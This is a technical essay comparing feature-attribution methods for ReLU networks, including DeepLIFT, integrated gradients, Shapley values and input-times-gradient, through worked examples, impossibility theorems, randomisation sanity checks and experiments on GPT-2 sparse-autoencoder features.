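RevealCancel matches the Shapley value here because each group contains only one input. Chen and colleagues describe Rescale as a Shapley calculation that treats all of a unit's inputs as one group, and RevealCancel as one that splits them into two groups. Within a group, both rules divide the credit in proportion to the weighted changes. For the earlier unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), both changes are positive, so RevealCancel gives (4/3, 2/3), as Rescale does, while the Shapley value is (1.5, 0.5). More groups would bring the rule closer to the Shapley value, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

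Depth adds another source of error. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out that the chain rule does not hold for Shapley values in general, so a correct division at every layer may not give a correct division for the whole network. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require an evaluation for every subset of features. A network with 18 inputs that predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease required 262,144 evaluations per patient.

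RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. For example, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) is off at both the baseline and the input (2, 2). Rescale gives attributions of (0, 0), but RevealCancel gives (½, −½) because x₁ alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale where a weak signal below a threshold is probably noise, and in their DNA network Rescale gave cleaner results in the convolutional layers.

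### No list of numbers predicts every removal

Every list in the table fails in at least one column, and so would any other pair of numbers. To predict all three drops, R₁ and R₂ would each have to equal 2 and also add up to 2, which is impossible.

Proposition 4 in the 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues concerns Sensitivity-n, the requirement that attributions predict the effect of removing any n features. It states that input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP and single-feature ablation satisfy this for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. If each attribution equals the effect of removing that feature alone, then two attributions predict the effect of removing both features only if the separate effects add up to the joint effect. In a model with interactions, they generally don't. For a network with d inputs, an attribution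 map has only d numbers to account for 2ᵈ − 1 possible removals.

Attributions that exactly predict the effect of removing any subset of features exist at every input if and only if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. This condition is slightly weaker than linearity. The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is not linear, but its attributions predict every removal exactly at any input, because neither feature affects what the other contributes. Exact prediction therefore fails because of interactions between features, which a network can have without biases, as F does.

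### The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

People also use attributions to infer how changing a feature would affect the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can be useless for this. They do not prove, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

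The argument concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. A user who sees only the attributions wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls.

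The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Feature j can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond the range being tested, and some of the baseline lies in the part outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour, it must contain every continuous function that shows this behaviour while feature j is within δ of its current value, whatever the other features are, and that consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

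The conclusion is that, for every test based on the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting the first behaviour when the model has the second. A coin toss that ignores the model has a specificity and sensitivity that add up to one, and no test can do better in the worst case.

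The proof constructs models that differ near the input but compensate for the difference elsewhere. Compare these one-input networks at x = 2 with a zero baseline:

f = ReLU(x − 1)

g = 2 ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1)

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method attributes 1 to x in both networks. But at x = 2, f is rising and g is falling. Input-times-gradient is not complete here, but it distinguishes the two networks by giving 2 for f and −2 for g.

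The theorem concerns the worst case, but the same problem arises in simple families of models. Bilodeau and colleagues study functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, for suitable baseline distributions, the attribution has the opposite sign to the derivative in 25% to 50% of cases. With a zero baseline, the attribution is a − 1 and the derivative is na − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1. The probability of this is about 15% for n = 2 and approaches 34% as n grows.

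### Which assumptions bias-free ReLU networks meet

The first assumption is about the data and the baseline, not the network. A zero baseline satisfies it if the feature is more than δ from zero and can be either positive or negative.

Bias-free ReLU networks do not meet the second assumption, although, as Bilodeau and colleagues say, sufficiently large ordinary ReLU networks do. Suppose the output of a bias-free network depends only on feature j while that feature is within δ of its current value. Every point where the feature has the same sign is a scaled copy of a point within that range, so homogeneity fixes the output there too, and it must follow a straight line through the origin. The proof needs to adjust the function between the input and the baseline, which homogeneity prevents.

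In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, the three methods agree, so dividing a feature's attribution by its nonzero value gives the exact derivative. Integrated gradients can then show whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output, which the theorem rules out for richer model classes.

For larger changes, the impossibility result applies again. Compare F with G = ReLU(x₂), which is also bias-free. At (3, 2), both networks output 2, and all three methods give them the attributions (0, 2). Setting x₁ to zero reduces F's output to 0 but leaves G's at 2. A test that uses only the attributions must give the same answer for both networks, so in the worst case it can do no better than guessing whether ablating x₁ matters.

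A change in x₁ smaller than an ablation can also lower the output, even when x₁ has zero attribution. The network ReLU(0.7x₁) − ReLU(0.7x₁ − x₂) also has the attributions (0, 2) at (3, 2), but its output starts to fall once x₁ drops below about 2.86. Moving the coefficient 0.7 closer to 2/3 brings that point as close to 3 as we like. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the derivative identifies sensitivity to small enough changes, with one definition of "small enough" for a whole class of models. That is too strong for a class containing this family of networks, because no single definition works for all of them, though the statement holds for each network separately.

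### Knowing the local formula is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret show that one number per input cannot in general capture both the weights and the constant of a local linear formula, but their result also has an exception for bias-free networks. They require a map to have two properties. The first, "weak dependence", means that the map stays the same throughout a region where the network follows one linear formula. The second is a broader version of completeness than the usual one, and requires only that the map and the input together determine the output.

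In their supplement, they note that their proof does not apply to ReLU networks without biases. In those networks, the plain derivative has both properties because it is constant within each region and its products with the inputs sum to the output.

For F at (3, 2), the derivative is (0, 1), which is correct wherever x₁ > x₂ > 0, because F = x₂ there. Ablating x₁ moves the input out of that region, to where F no longer equals x₂. FullGrad, which adds the bias terms, would not help, because F has no biases.

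### What the axioms guarantee

Completeness is still useful when someone uses the score as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, because it ensures that the attributions account for the full amount. It also allows attributions to be reported as percentages of the score, which make sense only if the attributions add up to it. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in a model predicting whether a molecule would be active against a target, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

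Another axiom guarantees that a feature gets zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. The function can still depend on a feature that gets zero, as F does on x₁, but people do infer from a zero that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

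Sundararajan and colleagues defend axioms because experiments cannot easily distinguish a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or an effect of unnatural test inputs. If a method provably satisfies an axiom, it cannot be the cause when that property seems to fail. In another chemistry model, integrated gradients gave identical attributions to atoms bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the network's architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

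More than one method satisfies the axioms, however. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline, but any path along which no input reverses direction gives attributions that are complete, linear and independent of how the network is built. For F at (3, 2), raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of (0, 2), while raising x₂ first gives (2, 0).

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to single out the straight line by adding a symmetry requirement that interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines receive equal attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) shows that this is not enough, because a path can be straight in that case and bend otherwise. Its proof that the straight line is unique among such paths also requires attributions to stay the same when a feature and its baseline change units.

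In a 2019 paper, Ancona and colleagues similarly claim that only Shapley values satisfy completeness, symmetry, linearity, zero credit for unused features, and continuity. Integrated gradients fails only continuity here. As x₁ falls from 2.01 to 1.99 with x₂ at 2, its attributions for F jump from (0, 2) to (1.99, 0). But the claim about Shapley values is too strong, because another method also satisfies all five conditions. It splits the line from baseline to input at its midpoint, computes Shapley values for each half and adds them. At (3, 2) it gives (0.75, 1.25), while ordinary Shapley values give (1, 1).

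### When disagreement is harmless

Two correct methods can disagree because they answer different questions, and one method can give different results with two baselines for the same reason. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. His age and sex were important when the baseline was the general population. When the baseline was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. A doctor advising him would probably prefer the second comparison, since the man can change how active he is.

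Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable if nobody has said what the attribution is for, but once someone has, there may be a right answer. If the attribution is meant to show how F changes when x₁ becomes zero, then (0, 2) is wrong for that purpose, however many methods produce it, because the output falls by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then, where possible, evaluating the model directly on changed inputs. For F at (3, 2), this takes one extra evaluation, F(0, 2).

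## Tests of agreeing attributions against interventions and randomised weights

Attribution methods can agree closely with one another and still predict measured effects poorly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three methods to a small ReLU network and found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between them. None of the three correlated above 0.28 with the effects of changing the same features inside a language model, though part of that gap comes from the experiment's design.

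### Steering features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They read its seventh-layer activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of 32,768 features, few of which are active at once. They then trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The first probe is linear. The second has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and uses only 116 features, chosen because they are active in at least 5% of sentences and have a nonzero weight in the linear probe.

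They attributed each probe's score with integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. The baseline was the average of 100 training sentences, and input-times-gradient multiplied the gradient by the input's difference from that baseline. For the ReLU probe, they computed SHAP with DeepExplainer, a program that averages DeepLIFT attributions over many baselines, here the same 100 sentences.

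On the linear probe, all three methods give feature j the attribution wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ), so they agree perfectly by algebra. On the ReLU probe, integrated gradients correlated at 0.80 with input-times-gradient and at 0.62 with SHAP, while input-times-gradient and SHAP correlated at 0.42. DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients in a network with one hidden layer, so apart from a small numerical integration error, integrated gradients and SHAP differ here only because one uses a single average baseline and the other averages over 100 baselines.

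To measure effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one feature's activation at a time by an amount scaled to its usual size, converted the features back into activations and ran the rest of GPT-2. They recorded the change in the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful" as the next word. The comparison run passed through the autoencoder too, so its reconstruction error did not count as an effect. When they changed only the last token, the rank correlations over the 116 features were:

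| Probe and method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear, probe weight alone | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| ReLU, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| ReLU, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| ReLU, input-times-gradient | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of causal faithfulness. The linear probe supports this most clearly, since the methods agreed perfectly there but the correlation was only 0.256. However, a linear attribution predicts exactly how the probe's score changes when any set of features returns to the baseline, so it is completely faithful to the probe. The correlation is low because GPT-2 uses the features differently from the probe. An experiment that attributes one network and intervenes on another can detect attributions that mislead about the second,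 but it cannot show whether the attribution is faulty or the probe is unrepresentative.

Sampling error is a simpler explanation for the near-zero correlations with direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed attributions over 2,000 held-out sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same data, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly random. The SHAP attributions of the ReLU probe have the same problem, because swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every DeepLIFT attribution and leaves the size unchanged. All three methods also used the same 100 baseline sentences, so shared sampling error may account for some of their agreement.

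Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values. Among active features, the correlation with the size of the effect was 0.202 for the linear probe and 0.077 for the ReLU probe. These correlations are also low, but the attributions were for the last token, while the ablation changed every token.

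The sample is also small, at 116 features, so a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.44. The experiment covers one layer of one old model on one task and leaves out rarely active features.

### Inserting and deleting a known word

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known changes to sentences. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and inserted a clause such as "it was wonderful" into others that had no sentiment word. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions.

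They then tested whether the attributions ranked features whose activations had changed above other features chosen at random. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. SHAP values for the edited sentence scored 0.792 on insertions and 0.520 on deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence, and suggest that a deletion may spread small changes over many features.

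Another possible explanation is that the probe reads the activations at the last token, and the inserted clause is at the end of the sentence, while a deleted word could be anywhere. SHAP values averaged over other sentences also scored 0.792 on insertions, although they are the same for every sentence, so an attribution can succeed on this test without identifying what changed in a particular sentence. The inserted clauses are so alike that they probably change many of the same features each time.

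An edit with a known cause can expose an attribution that omits it. But the AUROC uses only the order of the features, so it would not detect attributions that are far too large or too small. It also counts a feature as correct if its activation changed, whether or not that change affected the output. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated the features in the edited sentences, the effects correlated with the SHAP values at 0.536 for insertions and 0.254 for deletions.

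### Deletion and unrealistic inputs

Removing features can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose two features are always equal and positive in the data, and a bias-free network computes

F = ReLU(x₁) + 10 ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)

The second ReLU is off for every real input, so its weights get zero gradient when the network is trained on such data. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give (1, 0). Setting x₁ to zero turns the second ReLU on and raises the output to 10. The attributions would therefore do badly on a deletion test, although they correctly describe the network near every real input.

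The same concern applies to tests that mask pixels and to the word deletions in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, where DeepLIFT did worse than integrated gradients. DeepLIFT did better on a pixel-masking test in *Playing the network backward*, scoring 5.29 against 5.83 for integrated gradients (lower is better).

That paper also measured how often the largest attribution fell on the labelled object, which requires no altered images. The rate was 72.7% for DeepLIFT and 63.5% for integrated gradients. This test can detect maps that highlight irrelevant parts of the image, but it assumes that the network relies on the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

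Another remedy is to retrain the network after removing features, a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". *AGOP-IxG* used it on two tabular datasets, one about income and one about credit-card default. For each attribution method, the procedure sets the features with the largest average attributions to their training means, trains a new network and records its accuracy. A lower area under the accuracy curve is better. On the income data, the area was 0.3940 for integrated gradients and 0.3942 for input-times-gradient. On the credit data, it was 0.3813 and 0.3834, respectively. All five methods in the comparison were within 0.01 of one another on each dataset.

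Retraining lets the new network adapt to the missing features, but the result describes the new network. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can switch to the other. Removing the feature the original network used then does not reduce accuracy. Averaging over the dataset also hides errors in individual attributions.

### Replacing the trained weights

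A map that reflects what a network has learned should change if random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 by randomising its weights in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer. After several steps, the maps from integrated gradients and input-times-gradient still showed the outline of a bird.

When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation with the original map reflected the visual resemblance, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

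Multiplication by the input explains much of this. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (0) and the rest are white (1), and multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.98 when pixels are ranked by absolute value, because the black pixels rank lowest in both. When the signs are kept, the expected correlation is 0, because the white pixels receive positive and negative attributions at random. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and found that the image dominated the product, especially for images with many zeros.

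Edges can survive for a second reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the derivative is constant there and can change only near an edge. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map that looks like a drawing of the object.

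This small network has no biases, and in such networks the three methods provably give identical attributions for any weights, trained or random. The randomisation test must therefore give all three the same result for this network.

In networks with biases, the evidence for DeepLIFT is similar to that for the other two methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed DeepLIFT maps. For integrated gradients on an Inception model, randomising the last layer brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero.

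Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing that carries over to new images, yet the digit's shape was still prominent in the maps from integrated gradients and input-times-gradient. The signs of the attributions changed more clearly than the shape did, but an analyst looking only at the shape could mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

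Randomisation tests can detect a method that ignores the weights or the labels, but they cannot show that a method which responds to them does so correctly. Reversing the sign of every attribution, both before and after randomisation, would leave the correlation between the maps unchanged. A method that passed the test would still pass, even though it would now present all the evidence for a class as evidence against it.

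The result of the randomisation test can also depend on the images. Adebayo and colleagues rejected guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, because its maps hardly changed when the weights were random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from the trained network highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network, and guided backpropagation passed. When an image has only one prominent object, trained and untrained networks may both produce maps of it, which makes their maps hard to tell apart.

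### Why DeepLIFT keeps information about later layers

Some methods fail the randomisation test because their backward rules produce almost the same relevance pattern whatever vector they start from. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved this for rules that pass back only positive contributions, such as one common variant of LRP. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to almost the same direction.

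Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and let the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two classes:

| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers, the two classes have almost the same map. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, if each layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the two vectors stay at right angles through any number of layers.

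DeepLIFT multiplies by the network's own weights, including the negative ones, so a positive signal at one layer can become negative at the next. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that this mixing of signs matters. When they altered DeepLIFT to propagate positive and negative contributions separately, its maps lost information about later layers, as the theory predicted. Integrated gradients and input-times-gradient use ordinary derivatives and do not lose this information. Neither does epsilon-LRP, which equals input-times-gradient in ReLU networks.

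Sixt and colleagues measured the loss directly by putting two random vectors into a late layer, passing both back and comparing their directions. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified backward rules reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but DeepLIFT did not. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The rules that failed gave almost identical maps, while on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. (They also found a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept guided backpropagation's maps unchanged when early layers became random.)

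A method that fails this test cannot explain why a network chose one class over another, but it can pass and still mispredict the effects of ablation, as all three methods do for the earlier network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. The test with random vectors also checks only the backward rule, so it would not reveal a poorly chosen baseline.

### Features planted in the data

Researchers can build data in which they know the important features. *AGOP-IxG* generated three tasks with 20 features each, of which five or six determined the class and the rest were noise. It trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers, then measured the attributions' rank correlation with the features' intended importance and the share of attribution that went to noise. It again computed SHAP values with DeepExplainer, using 200 baselines.

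| Task | Measure | Integrated gradients | Input-times-gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Rank correlation | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.642 |
| Linear | Noise share | 24.5% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Nonlinear | Rank correlation | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.511 |
| Nonlinear | Noise share | 45.3% | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Interactions | Rank correlation | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.466 |
| Interactions | Noise share | 52.6% | 53.6% | 49.6% |

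On the last two tasks, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient scored almost the same, and both gave about half of their attribution to noise features. Dividing attribution equally among all features would have given noise 70% to 75%. A user who took the similar scores as confirmation would have been misled, because both methods had the same weakness.

The attributions may still have been faithful to the networks. On these two tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random errors, but only about 85% on test data. They had memorised the errors, and may well have used the noise features to do so. If they did, it is correct to give those features some credit. Planted features show what a network should have learned, but it may also have learned to use other features.

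The benchmark also favours one definition of importance, because for the nonlinear tasks it computes the correct answer by applying input-times-gradient to the formula that generated the labels. One formula is x₀x₁ + x₂. At x₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, the attributions it treats as correct are (1, 1, 0.8), so x₂ ranks last. Integrated gradients applied to the same formula with a zero baseline gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), so x₂ ranks first. The benchmark would give this answer a lower score, although it contains no error.

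In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs. It appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs was 0.92 on similarly watermarked test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

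The attributions hardly reflected this. For five methods, including integrated gradients and epsilon-LRP, Clark and colleagues measured the ratio of the average attribution inside the watermarked area to the average over the whole image. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether training had made the watermark informative explained at most 3%. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps. The watermark also received less attribution when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels, as expected of methods that multiply by the input.

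Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous image structure affects attributions more than anything the network has learned. That holds for the maps they measured, but they took absolute values first, discarding the signs that had separated trained from random networks in the earlier experiments. Their ratio would not distinguish a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog", whose attributions could be mostly positive, from one that the network ignores, whose positive and negative attributions could cancel.

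Some attribution to an uninformative watermark may also be correct. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had a watermark, so the watermark affected their output. The test can show whether a map reveals a known shortcut, which someone checking a medical classifier needs to know. It would miss attribution errors elsewhere in the image.

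### How people respond when methods disagree

Few users run tests like these. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all of them thought the raw values from different methods could not be compared.

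Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. On the tabular data, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients agreed strongly on every measure, but both disagreed strongly with the plain gradient. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A user could therefore find two agreeing methods to support either of two conflicting explanations. The methods pair up this way because input-times-gradient and integrated gradients multiply by the input, while the other two do not. These measures can detect conflicts between explanations but not errors the explanations share.

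Models can also be trained to have explanations that agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the training objective, which lets developers control how much a finished model's explanations disagree. This might produce a model that is easier to explain, for instance because it is closer to linear. Agreement in such a model shows that the training worked, but developers still need to test separately whether the explanations are faithful.

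In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and input-times-gradient in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the belief that SHAP suits tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.
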